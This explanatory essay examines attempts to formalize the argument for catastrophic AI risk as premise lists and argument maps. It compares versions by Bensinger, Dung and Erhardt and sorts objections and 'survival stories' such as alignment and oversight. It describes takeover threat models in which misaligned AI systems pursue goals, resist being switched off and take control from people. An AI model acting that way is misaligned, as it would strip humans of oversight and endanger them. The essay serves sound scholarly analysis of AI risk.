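# Can the case for catastrophic AI risk be formalized as an argument map?

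## What is an argument map, and why want one of the AI catastrophe case?

An argument map is a diagram or data structure that shows claims and how they support or attack one another. The main claim usually stands at the top, with the reasons for it below and further reasons and objections under each of those. Martin Davies, Ashley Barnett and Tim van Gelder, who teach reasoning with argument maps, distinguish them from similar diagrams in a chapter of Blair's collection *Studies in Critical Thinking* (2021). A mind map, for example, links ideas that someone associates with one another, without showing which claims are reasons for or against others.

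The AI catastrophe case is the argument that advanced AI is likely enough to kill or permanently disempower humanity to warrant serious concern. It goes like this. Companies are trying to build AI systems that outdo people at science, engineering and strategy, and they will probably succeed. These systems will pursue goals, because systems that do so are useful. Developers can't reliably give a system exactly the goals they intend, so some powerful systems will be misaligned, meaning that they pursue other goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach if a system has more resources and nobody can switch it off, so a misaligned system has reason to take control from people, and a capable enough one will succeed.

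### The missing argument

In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers asked on Twitter for a canonical source for this argument, preferably "laid out as an explicit argument with premises and a conclusion". Chalmers had already analysed the older idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines, in *The Singularity* (2010). Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the catastrophe case, replied with lists of points. Chalmers saw "lots of relevant considerations there but no clear central chain of reasoning", and eventually proposed a formulation himself.

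Others tried to fill the gap that May. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger wrote out five premises in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can reason as broadly as a person). He calls the structure artificial because he holds that people who expect ruin got there by updating probabilities on many lines of evidence, which differ from person to person. He means the list only to organize discussion, so that readers can say which premise they want to examine. Jonathan Erhardt's *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* broke the case into sixteen numbered lines. Erhardt thought this style shorter than an essay, though not always better, and useful because it forces a writer to see how the ideas fit together.

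Critics of the case for catastrophic AI risk have no agreed text to rebut. In December 2023 Matthew Barnett, in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, asked effective altruists, a community that takes the risk unusually seriously, for the best single article arguing that an AI catastrophe this century is more than 10% likely. Barnett wanted something to rebut, and described his own disagreements as "all over the place". The post lists twelve of them, from whether AI systems would coordinate against people to how bad human disempowerment would be. It also lists seven points on which Barnett disagrees with other sceptics, for example in expecting that AI systems will be goal-directed and will one day be able to defeat humanity. Labelling Barnett "for" or "against" the case would leave out most of these views. Two years later Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in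 *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, still found "no standard argument to respond to".

The objections are no better organized. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* notes that scepticism has received plenty of media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment. The physicist Michael Nielsen set aside a few weeks to settle his opinion, but reports in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that it took several months. He gave up on the conventional essay form and wrote the result as an imaginary interview.

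### Premises, support and attack

An argument, in the definition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021), is a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, analyse about the shortest version of the AI case that anyone could write, with two premises. Drawn as an outline, with an objection added to each premise for illustration, it looks like this:

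- Conclusion: AI systems will destroy humanity.
  - Premise 1: AI systems will become extremely powerful.
    - Objection: technical progress will stall first.
  - Premise 2: If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.
    - Objection: developers will learn to control them in time.

The argument is valid, which means that true premises would guarantee the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* explains that validity depends on an argument's form. This argument would therefore remain valid if "hamsters" replaced "AI systems". The parties dispute whether it is also sound, which requires true premises as well as validity. Validity alone is easy to achieve, because anyone who finds a gap between the premises and the conclusion can close it by adding a premise of the form "if all of the above, then the conclusion", though they must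 then defend that premise.

Most support in the AI debate is weaker than this, because the premises make the conclusion more probable without guaranteeing it. New information can therefore undermine a probabilistic argument, whereas a valid argument stays valid whatever premises are added. For example, "Training often produces unintended goals, so this system probably has some" is reasonable until one learns that auditors have searched this system thoroughly and found none.

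An argument can be attacked in two ways. A rebuttal is an objection that a claim is false, and an undercut is an objection that the premises, even if true, do not support the conclusion. Each of the two objections in the outline above rebuts one premise. Erhardt's version shows how an undercut can become a rebuttal. It starts from the claim that most possible utility functions (formal descriptions of what a system is trying to bring about) are hostile to human values, adds that the training method is an unreliable way of picking one, and infers that the AI will most likely end up with a hostile one. A critic could undercut this inference by granting both premises but objecting that training, however unreliable, does not draw blindly from all possible goals, so counting those goals shows little about the result. But Erhardt anticipates this gap and includes a separate premise that if most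 utility functions are hostile, an unreliable process will most likely pick a hostile one. The same objection then becomes a rebuttal of that premise. Much of the appeal of writing an argument out in full is that it tends to turn a vague sense that something does not follow into a numbered sentence that someone can deny.

Premises also differ in how they combine. In the two-premise argument, neither premise supports the conclusion without the other, so rebutting either one leaves the conclusion unsupported. Other reasons support a claim separately. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives three reasons to expect superhuman AI systems to be goal-directed: goal-directed behaviour is valuable, for instance economically; training may produce it by accident; and systems that have a little of it may come to have more over time. Even if nobody could make money from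 goal-directed AI, training might still produce it by accident.

### Credences and cruxes

Few participants simply accept or reject the premises. They have credences, that is, degrees of belief from 0 to 1, and these lie very far apart. Sean Herrington, Paul Hindoian and colleagues (2026), in *We made a map of the doom debate*, cite the AI researcher Yann LeCun's figure for the chance of extinction, below 0.01%, and that of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, above 99.99%. Their own map, an interactive tree on a website, connects such figures to the beliefs behind them by means of conditional probability, the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. Let *E* be an existential catastrophe within 30 years and *A* the claim that AI is making *E* more likely. Then

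P(*E*) = P(*A*) × P(*E* | *A*) + P(not *A*) × P(*E* | not *A*).

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in *A* and thinks catastrophe is 20% likely if *A* is true and 2% likely if it is false. Their overall probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.128, or about 13%. The tree then splits the AI branch further, into worlds where most of the danger comes from one AI system and worlds where it comes from several, and continues splitting in the same way.

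A claim is a crux for a person if changing their mind about it would also change their mind about the conclusion. If someone fears catastrophe only because they believe developers will get a single try at aligning a superhuman system, persuading them that there will be many tries would remove the fear. The number of tries is not a crux for someone who also expects governments to hand over control voluntarily, however strongly they feel about it, because they would still have a reason to fear catastrophe. Whether a claim is a crux therefore depends on a person's other beliefs, so a list of premises isn't enough to identify the cruxes.

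### Four grades of formalization

"Formalizing" the case can mean several things, which ask for different amounts of work and give different things back.

The least demanding way to formalize the case is to list its premises, as Bensinger and Erhardt did. The author has to commit to a wording for each premise, and readers can then refer to a specific one.

The next grade is an argument map in the ordinary sense, a drawing that shows which premises work together, which reasons give separate support, and what attacks what. Davies and colleagues put each premise in its own box, because each needs its own justification, and draw a common envelope around premises that work together. Their software draws the boxes and lines but does not check whether any inference is good.

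At the third grade, a procedure computes which arguments are acceptable. It takes the arguments and the attacks between them, then applies a stated rule to find the sets of arguments that a person can accept together. Suppose an objection attacks the AI case, a reply attacks the objection, and nothing attacks the reply. Under the usual rules, the reply is accepted, the objection is rejected, and the case is acceptable again. In the purest form of the method, the abstract argumentation framework, the computation ignores what the arguments are about, so any three arguments with the same pattern of attacks would get the same verdict.

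The fourth grade computes a probability for the conclusion from numbers the author supplies, as in Herrington and colleagues' tree. It does not build on the third, since one can calculate a probability without drawing an attack. Anyone who wants their own result has to put numbers on their beliefs, but Herrington and colleagues' site lets users set a probability higher up the tree instead of filling in every node. The site then ignores the nodes below that point when it calculates the total.

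### Five tests

The hope for all four grades of map is that they will make objections easier to address. A more formal map is not automatically more useful, and there are five ways to check whether a map helps with objections.

1. Each objection has a place. A person with a doubt should be able to find the premise or inference that the doubt attacks. Many of Barnett's twelve disagreements would pass easily, such as the one about whether AI values will be alien. The one about how bad human disempowerment would be, from a utilitarian perspective, is harder. It contradicts no prediction about AI, and Bensinger's five premises, which end in the death of all humans, include no line on value for it to attack. Readers of Herrington and colleagues' tree ran into the same trouble from the other side. One could find no node for the speed of AI progress, for whether present alignment techniques will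 keep working, or for whether governments will take the risk seriously.

2. Restatements of one objection are merged. Davies and colleagues observe that students given a debate in prose often count the blunders on each side and decide against the side with more of them, although a bad reason for a conclusion makes it neither more nor less credible. Sheer repetition can mislead in the same way, and ten phrasings of one objection ought to occupy one box. Deciding what counts as the same objection takes care, though. "Nobody need give AI systems goals" and "training cannot produce goals" sound alike, but Grace's point about goals that arise by accident is an answer to one and the very thing that the other denies. A mapper who merged them would lose the reply.

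3. The objection's effect on the conclusion can be traced. In the example that Davies and colleagues use, an objection defeats one premise, the reason containing that premise fails, and a second reason for the same conclusion is untouched. In a probability tree the effect is a quantity. With the figures above, raising the chance of catastrophe in AI-driven worlds by ten percentage points raises the total by six, while the same change in the other branch raises it by four. Tracing shows how much an objection would matter if it succeeded. Whether it succeeds is a separate question, and no amount of structure answers it.

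4. Independent mappers produce similar maps. If two competent people draw the same debate and get different structures, then what a reader learns from either depends on who held the pen. There is reason to worry. *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014) argues that there may be no fact of the matter about whether premises work together or separately. Grace's list shows how this could happen: the third reason, that systems with some goal-directedness will acquire more, seems to need one of the other two to get started, so one mapper might hang it beside them and another underneath. The AI tree offers a small natural experiment. According to *Are we locked into p doom* (2026), by a member of the project that made it, several members drew their own versions. One that they worked on together gave a dozen nodes to the AI's capabilities and two to the world around it. Its author concluded that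 the team had never agreed on what its terms meant, and built a rival tree in which the vulnerable environment comes first and AI is one mechanism among many. These were colleagues with a common purpose; opponents would presumably diverge more.

5. Users judge better, or at least find their cruxes. Here there is encouraging evidence of a general kind. Davies and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which intensive courses in argument mapping raised scores on critical-thinking tests by about 0.8 of a standard deviation, more than twice the typical gain from a standard course. That result concerns people who spent a long time making maps, on questions with better and worse answers. It does not settle whether someone who looks at a finished map of a contested forecast will judge the forecast any better. Finding cruxes is a more modest aim, and Herrington and colleagues have automated a version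 of it. Their site takes two people's numbers and calculates, node by node, how far one person's total would move if the other won them over on that point. In their example, persuading person A that a world with several dangerous AI systems carries a 15% risk instead of 10% moves A's total by 2.2 percentage points. On some nodes agreement would drive the totals further apart, as when a pessimist gives way on the one matter where the optimist is gloomier. The calculation can only find disagreements that the tree has nodes for, and one reader complained that its last two branchings, on what the AI knows and expects, had nothing to do with the risk as they saw it. A reply from the project's side conceded the difficulty: in a structure meant for everyone, some parts will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

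## What does the case look like when written out as premises?

Bensinger's five premises, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, concern what he calls STEM-level AGI, meaning AI that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. In plain words they are:

1. A system of this kind that understands its situation, and does not value human survival for its own sake, will want to kill all humans if it can.
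2. Such systems will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Developers will scale early systems up until they understand their situation and are able to kill everyone.
4. If 1 to 3 hold, and very probably no breakthrough comes before the first such system, then early systems will very probably kill everyone.
5. Very probably no breakthrough comes in time, either in alignment or in global coordination.

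He qualifies each of the first three with "as a strong default." "Early" means within five years of a developer correctly recognizing that it could build such a system within a year.

Most of the reasoning is in the claims that support each premise. To support premise 1, for example, Bensinger claims that these systems will pursue goals, that most goals give a reason to get rid of people, and that even the most careful developers will struggle to remove that reason. He needs the last claim because careful developers might otherwise use their own system to stop everyone else's.

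Premise 5 is stronger than the argument requires, since an alignment breakthrough could come and still not be enough. Bensinger keeps it because he thinks it is probably true, and because a bad outcome looks more overdetermined if the stronger claim is defensible. A critic who shows that a breakthrough is likely would therefore show that the argument is unsound, but the danger may be almost as great.

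The philosopher Leonard Dung wrote an academic version, partly to give critics a clear target:

1. By 2100, humanity will be capable of building AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by then, someone will build it.
3. If someone builds it, someone will build a misaligned one.
4. If someone builds a misaligned one, at least one such system will try to disempower humanity.
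5. If one tries, humanity will be permanently disempowered by 2100.

Each premise starts where the previous one ends, so the argument is valid. The premises contain no hedges, so readers express doubt through the credence they give each one. Dung suggests treating the probability that all five premises are true as a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, because AI could also disempower humanity in other ways, such as through deliberate misuse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already built a similar argument with six premises and a probability for each.

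The same evidence can count against one list and not the other. If leading developers usually got alignment right, that would be evidence against Bensinger's premise 2, which describes what such systems are like by default. Dung's third premise could still be true, because it requires only one misaligned system among all those that companies, states and perhaps private citizens build.

Dung's wording also makes it hard to see which premise some objections target. Dung calls a system capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. This makes the fifth premise true almost by definition (it could fail only if the takeover finished after 2100). A system that other AI systems would stop is not capable in this sense. The objection that others would stop a rogue system therefore applies to the earlier premises, about whether anyone can and will build a capable one, even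 though it appears to target the fifth.

Erhardt's version for analytic philosophers is looser. Erhardt argues that most possible goals are hostile to human values because satisfying a goal takes resources, resources are limited, and any two goals therefore typically compete. The conclusion doesn't follow from this alone, since two farmers who draw water from the same river compete, but neither need ruin the other. Erhardt argues that training is unreliable by comparing it with natural selection, which gave humans a variety of desires and not the single goal of spreading their genes. Erhardt labels this an argument from analogy, with a question mark, and acknowledges that not every step is valid.

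The three lists reach different conclusions. Bensinger's ends with the death of all humans within a few years of the technology's invention, and Dung's with a permanent loss of control by 2100, of which extinction is one form. Erhardt concludes that the world will move significantly towards being hostile to human values, but sets no date. Someone who expects people to survive indefinitely under AI rule would accept Dung's conclusion and reject Bensinger's.

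### What the hedges do

A claim that holds "as a strong default" has exceptions, so three such claims can each be likely without being likely to all hold together. Suppose each claim holds 80% of the time, given that the others do. All three then hold together 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of the time, which is too low to call "very likely". At 95% each, the figure is 86%.

Bensinger's argument is still valid, but only because premise 4 links the three defaults to "very probably". He expects critics to grant the defaults but deny that they are jointly strong enough. He writes that he could answer by switching to a probabilistic argument, or by stipulating that "strong default" means strong enough to make premise 4 true. The stipulation would protect premise 4 but make the first three premises harder to defend, so the argument as a whole would be no stronger. Those three premises would need defaults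 of perhaps 95%, where 80% might have seemed enough.

### "AGI" and "goal"

Much of the dispute under Bensinger's post was about what his terms meant. One commenter asked whether "par-human" reasoning meant the level of one person or of all humanity, and, if one person, which percentile. Another objected that STEM is a domain, not a level. Bensinger tentatively suggested the top 5% of Americans with science doctorates, and said he wanted to include the ability to run experiments and use physical tools. He had conceded from the start that the term has no formal definition.

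The same commenter pointed out that human scientists meet the definition, and asked why they can't already perform the world-changing feats that Bensinger expects of AGI. Bensinger replied that the weakest STEM-level systems couldn't either, but that he expects far more powerful ones to follow within a few years. The danger therefore arises at a level above the definition's threshold. Premise 3 has to show that AI will progress from one level to the other, and critics who expect slow progress can object there, however the definition is settled. Another commenter thought that premise 1 needed a different kind of system, one that could redesign the world economy to run without people, since a system that depended on human industry would have reason to keep humans alive.

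Bensinger uses "goal" in a deliberately weak sense, in which a system only has to steer towards outcomes to have one. It need not be conscious, have only one goal, keep the same goal over time or contain a model of itself. In the comments, he says that a system has a goal if it competently arranges the world to get more novel experiences, but not if it merely picks whichever action least resembles its earlier ones.

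This weak definition makes it easier to argue that AGI will have goals, but harder to argue that those goals will be lethal. One commenter objected that a system may prefer some outcomes to others, and act competently on those preferences, without having the consistent ranking of all outcomes that would push it to maximize anything. The commenter thought such a system could still be frightening, but that much of the case for expecting it to kill everyone came from picturing a relentless maximizer. If an advocate uses the weak sense of "goal" to defend the first step and the strong sense to defend the next, the argument may look valid but is not.

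### Does the standard argument use "intelligence" in two senses?

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) make this kind of objection to the word "intelligence". They reconstruct the standard argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, known as the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

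Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but they read "intelligence" differently in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human abilities and more. In the orthogonality thesis, the word means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to a given end. An argument that changes the meaning of a term between premises is invalid, so they test this one with each meaning used throughout.

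If both premises are about general intelligence, the system is better than people at everything, including reflecting on goals. People sometimes conclude that a goal of theirs is bad and drop it, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more intelligent system could not do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, it is hard to see where the danger comes from. Programs already play Go and chess far better than any human and threaten nobody, because they consider only the board. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to think about the world outside the game and realize, for instance, that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. But Müller and Cannon argue that a system that can think of that should also be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go, and they find the line between the two kinds of thought arbitrary.

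Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The Go program can consider the ethical thoughts, but it may not accept them, because intelligence also involves rejecting falsehoods. If "better" means "leads to more wins", then keeping a promise is not better when the number of wins is the same, and a very intelligent Go program will see that. It also won't usually change its goal on reflection, because it can only judge a proposed new goal by its current one, and by that standard switching nearly always looks like a mistake.

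Häggström admits that this depends on what "better" means. If there are moral facts independent of anyone's goals, the matter is less settled, though Häggström doesn't think that is enough to defeat the argument. Another weak point is the claim that goals are stable. A biologist asked Häggström why a system built to make paperclips couldn't realize that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that if a system switched for that reason, paperclips were never its real goal. This answer makes the stability of goals largely a matter of definition, and leaves open whether the systems that companies build will have goals in this sense.

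Users of the forum LessWrong also discussed Müller and Cannon's paper at length, under the title *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*. One critic objected to the words "would be out of human control", because most people who worry about AI believe only that it could be. Müller and Cannon answered that they had meant "definitely", and that the argument perhaps takes a different form if it doesn't need this claim. Several critics thought Müller and Cannon had misread the orthogonality thesis, which concerns what motivates a system, not what it can think about. A critic who believes in objective moral truth granted that an AI could discover most of the ethical claims on Müller and Cannon's list, but asked why knowing them would change its behaviour.

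Others offered counterexamples, including AIXI-tl, a mathematically defined agent whose goal never changes but which would need too much computation to exist. The reply was that AIXI cannot reason about its goals, so it doesn't show that a system could do so and still keep them. Human examples are harder to dismiss. Hitler and the mathematician Andrew Wiles were both generally intelligent, yet for years their aims were very different from each other's. One critic added that if an AI did revise its goals, it might change a friendly one into something worse.

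During the exchange, Müller and Cannon restated the argument more formally. The first premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent system that is out of human control and can have any goals, there is an existential risk. The second is that there is such a prospect, and the conclusion is that there is such a risk. This version is plainly valid, so their objection shifted from the argument's validity to the premise that one system could have both properties. They doubted whether a mind general enough to take over the world could keep a terrible goal. The human examples suggest that it could, though they do not show how likely that is.

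*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes a related objection about likelihood, that advocates defend the modest claim that intelligence and bad goals *can* go together, then argue as if they had shown something stronger. This objection applies less to the longer lists of premises. Dung uses the independence of intelligence and goals only to show that misalignment is possible, and gives separate reasons for thinking it likely, such as the difficulty of specifying what people want.

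### Whose reasons are these?

Bensinger concedes, with the word "artificial", that people did not come to expect ruin through his five premises, and he says it can be hard even to identify which evidence mattered most to a given person. He also tailored the list to its intended readers. In an earlier piece he argued, without discussing goals, that any course of action powerful enough to push the world into a hard-to-reach state tends to be dangerous. He includes goals here mainly because he thinks Chalmers's audience differs from his own. He writes about human survival because ordinary readers see at once why death is bad, although he considers it more important that AI would create nothing else of value.

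A premise list of this kind is a case that an advocate is prepared to defend in public, so it is fair to criticize it. But its premises need not be the claims that its author's own view depends on. A critic who refuted the claim about goals might barely change how likely Bensinger thinks ruin is.

Some advocates structure the argument differently. *The statement IABIED is true even if the book IABIED is …* (the abbreviation stands for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*) argues that the thesis would survive even if more than 95% of the book's specific arguments were wrong, because humanity has to solve many hard, independent problems at once and failing at any of them could be fatal. A critic can defeat a chain of premises by refuting just one, but would have to dispose of nearly every problem to defeat this argument. With twenty independent problems, each 90% likely to be solved in time,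 the chance of solving them all is only about 12%. That figure depends heavily on the problems being independent. If the same advance would solve most of them, the chance could be close to 90%.

### Does the 2025 book supply the missing text?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, is the obvious candidate for a standard text. Barnett and colleagues reject its thesis but consider it the closest thing to a canonical case. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares "do not cleanly lay out their premises" and that one of the book's three parts is entirely a story about a fictional AI.

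Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. Because this is a conditional, they don't need to forecast when superintelligence will be built. They also avoid the term "AGI", as Kraus (2025) notes in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, because people disagree so much about what it means.

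AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) gives the steps in order. Developers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers, without understanding the result. Training for good behaviour does not reliably produce the desires behind it, just as evolution favoured people who sought out energy-rich food, yet people went on to invent calorie-free sweeteners. The systems will therefore have strange goals, pursue them persistently and take what they need, and people would lose the resulting conflict. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how people would lose. They compare the conflict to a game against a strong chess program, which anyone can predict will win even though nobody can predict its moves.

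Reviewers who tried to extract the premises produced different lists. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a reviewer who agrees with about half of the case counts three explicit premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, pursuing what it wants would almost surely lead it to do so as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The reviewer adds two premises that the authors barely argue for: nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it long-term goals, and waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The last premise supports the authors' call for a worldwide ban more than their prediction.

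Kraus, by contrast, finds an argument in the book for the premise about goals. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chess program "wants" to win simply because it behaves as if it does, and infer that training a system to succeed is training it to want. This use of "wants" is close to Bensinger's weak sense of "goal" and has the same problem, because a program can want to win at chess in this sense without wanting anything outside the game.

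Other reviewers complain of missing premises or loaded definitions. In *More Was Possible*, Collier finds the book significantly less coherent than the authors' earlier writing and says they do not fully explain its premises. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* accuses them of building the conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The accusation has some force where the book discusses who would win, because if a superintelligence is defined as planning and strategizing better than any human, its victory can seem to follow from the definition alone. Kraus answers that intelligence is not the same as power, and that tighter security at AI companies and biology laboratories could block several of the moves in the book's story.

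The Argument's list of five premises omits an important one. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers must align a system while it is still too weak to kill everyone, and that their methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so. Both Barnett and colleagues and Kraus object that this requires a sharp break between the two stages. They see room for a long period in which people could find and fix problems. The reviewer for The Argument mentions that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight and calls this the weakest part of the book's argument, but does not count it among the premises.

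## Where do the objections attach?

Once the case has premises, anyone can ask a critic which one they deny. The two-premise argument that Cappelen and colleagues analyse is the simplest place to try this: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Because the argument is valid, humanity can survive only if at least one premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues call a way for this to happen a survival story, and discuss four:

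- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make them so.
- Alignment: powerful AI systems exist, but their goals give them no reason to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: some powerful systems do want to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Either plateau would make the first premise false, and alignment or oversight would make the second false. Survival here requires humanity to keep most of its population and its ability to make meaningful choices, not just avoid extinction. An AI government that left private life alone would be compatible with survival. These conditions must hold for a few thousand years, which makes every survival story harder to defend.

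### Trouble for each story

Someone who expects a technical plateau might argue that intelligence is a bundle of separate skills, so "more intelligent than people" means little. Cappelen and colleagues answer that millions of AI systems at roughly human level could be dangerous enough if they controlled much of the economy and many weapons. A shortage of training data might slow progress for decades, but the objection requires a plateau that lasts for millennia.

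A ban faces different problems. Governments and companies don't agree that the danger exists, each has much to gain from powerful AI, and any that stops alone leaves its rivals still creating the risk. An accident might change their minds, but one large enough to do so is less likely than a small one. The precedents are mixed. Cappelen and colleagues credit the Hindenburg disaster with ending the development of airships, but cars have not been banned even though they kill over a million people a year.

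One objection is that alignment requires less than it seems to, since an AI that cared only about mathematics might leave people alone. But companies want AI workers that help them beat competitors, so developers will train systems to take sides in human conflicts. Even an indifferent system would have instrumental reasons to take resources and resist control. If it left for outer space, its developers would go back to work on one they could exploit.

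Oversight has to be nearly perfect because small risks accumulate. If the chance of a fatal failure were one in a thousand each year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Cappelen and colleagues also expect that new abilities will sometimes develop faster than safety methods, and that developers will give up some control for more power whenever things seem safe.

They calculate the probability of destruction by multiplying the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true, the result is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%. At 10% each, it is about 66%, and at 90% each, it is 0.01%. Someone who finds alignment the most likely story might give the four stories 10%, 20%, 50% and 40%, which results in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21.6%.

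Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. If the chance of either plateau happening is at most 80%, then anyone who wants to stay below 5% must believe that alignment or oversight would succeed at least 75% of the time when neither does. They consider this a strong view. A critic who thinks developers are making good progress on alignment may disagree, so the 5% figure depends on how serious the difficulties with alignment and oversight are.

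They also say that their approach shifts the burden of proof, because sceptics now have to explain how humanity will survive instead of calling the catastrophe speculative. That is a fair demand on someone who is sure of survival. But a critic who thinks only that nobody has given good reasons for the second premise can have a low credence in it without offering such an explanation.

Some futures don't fit any of the stories well. If several misaligned AI systems fought one another to a permanent stalemate, humanity might survive. Cappelen and colleagues treat this as a limiting case of oversight, although nobody would be overseeing anything, and they treat rescue by God or aliens the same way. They also allow for an extra category of "other survival stories", which would make the list complete but leave unspecified what an objection in that category has to show.

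### Sorting by premise

Grace collected sixteen objections and sorted fifteen of them under three steps of the case: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be bad, and they will be able to overpower humanity. Each objection comes with a sketch of what the world might look like if it were right, which makes it easier to see what would count for or against it.

One objection is an undercut that relies on the difference between weak and strong senses of "goal". An AI could make plans to keep Walmart profitable without ever trying to seize the world's resources. Walmart might prefer such an AI, because relentless systems would be hard to use without doing damage. The premise that AI systems will have goals could then be true without supporting the next step.

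Another objection is a plain rebuttal of Yudkowsky's argument that human values are fragile. He argued that if boredom were left out, for instance, the ideal future might be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose looks wrong too, but image generators trained on faces almost never leave out the nose. A system that learned values from enough examples might make similarly small mistakes.

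Other objections are harder to assign to a single step. Grace doubts that many goals give a reason to take over the universe, since this is usually an absurdly inefficient way to get what one wants (her example is romance). She puts this objection under the third step because it depends on how difficult a takeover would be for an AI. But if she is right, few goals provide a motive for takeover, and motive belongs to the second step.

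Grace also imagines clever, power-hungry AI systems that can't own property, vote or win anyone's trust, and so gain little power. Which premise this attacks depends on a definition, as it did with Dung's word "capable". Cappelen and colleagues call a system extremely powerful only if it has the capabilities to threaten humanity's survival. If distrust and a lack of rights are enough to remove that threat, their first premise is false, though not because of a scientific barrier or a ban.

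The sixteenth objection applies to the whole argument. Grace replaces "AI systems" with "corporations" and finds that most of the reasoning still seems to work. Corporations pursue goals, their goals differ from humanity's, and they can do things that no individual can. Yet few people expect them to end the world, so the argument must be missing something. An advocate can answer that corporations consist of people, or aren't clever or coherent enough, but then has to add that difference to the premises, where critics can dispute it specifically.

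Grace concludes that the risk is a reasonable concern, but doesn't see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Many of the objections concern gaps in the argument that an advocate may be able to fill, so they lower confidence in the case without refuting it.

### Critics with more than one reason

*Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post, sorts people rather than objections into five groups. "Fizzlers" think superintelligence isn't coming, or won't come soon. "How-skeptics" think it couldn't take over, and "why-skeptics" think it wouldn't want to. "Solvabilists" expect people to solve the problem in time. "Anthropociders" think an AI takeover would be a good thing. They may accept every prediction in the case, so none of the four survival stories describes their view.

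The post treats each position as a complete refutation that takes the rest of the case for granted. Its author admits that this may leave out positions with "multiple complex dependencies", and notes that weaker positions can combine. Suppose someone expects superintelligence in thirty years and thinks alignment will take twenty. Neither estimate is reassuring alone, since alignment could take fifty years or superintelligence could arrive in ten. This person is optimistic because of how the two estimates compare, and a list that records one denial per critic will miss that comparison.

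Such critics may be common. In a UK poll cited in the post, 61% of the people who put the risk from AI below 1% expected something else to destroy civilization first, 34% said AI couldn't defeat humanity, and 35% said it wouldn't want to. These figures add up to 130%, so some people gave more than one reason.

The post also counts as fizzlers people who say that predictions of upheaval usually fail, or that those who warn about AI have ulterior motives. The point about motives isn't a reason to think that superintelligence won't arrive, since people with bad motives can be right. It makes more sense as an objection to a different argument for the risk.

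AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes such an argument, that people should take the risk seriously because experts do. The median estimates from several expert groups put the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment between 0.4% and 5%. If experts say this for money or attention, their opinions are weaker evidence, so the objection about motives is a proper undercut here. AI Impacts' own objection, that none of these groups has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead, is also an undercut.

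The other nine arguments include the familiar one about competent AI systems with bad goals, but several don't depend on it. For example, AI could help people develop catastrophic weapons, or give a few people the power to impose a future that everyone else would hate. Proving that AI systems will never have goals of their own would refute neither argument. The ten arguments don't necessarily describe ten separate dangers. AI Impacts warns that they often share scenarios and evidence, and that people may count them differently.

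Advocates can also disagree about which argument an objection addresses. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay called the claim that AI will have alien goals a red herring, arguing that any goal that left out part of what people want would be disastrous. Another replied that this may be a good argument, but it isn't Yudkowsky and Soares's.

### Is it a reason to doubt the risk, or to ignore it?

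Some popular objections have little bearing on whether AI will destroy humanity. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al.) sets out three of them as premises and conclusions.

The Distraction Argument has two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to steer legislation the same way. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion is that talk of existential risk distracts from this harm.

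Swoboda and colleagues doubt most of this. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the investment, and point out that California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Even someone who expects AI to kill everyone could accept the conclusion, because it concerns the priority given to the risk. It is also not enough to show that the priority is wrong, since if the risk were 10%, reducing it would justify some distraction.

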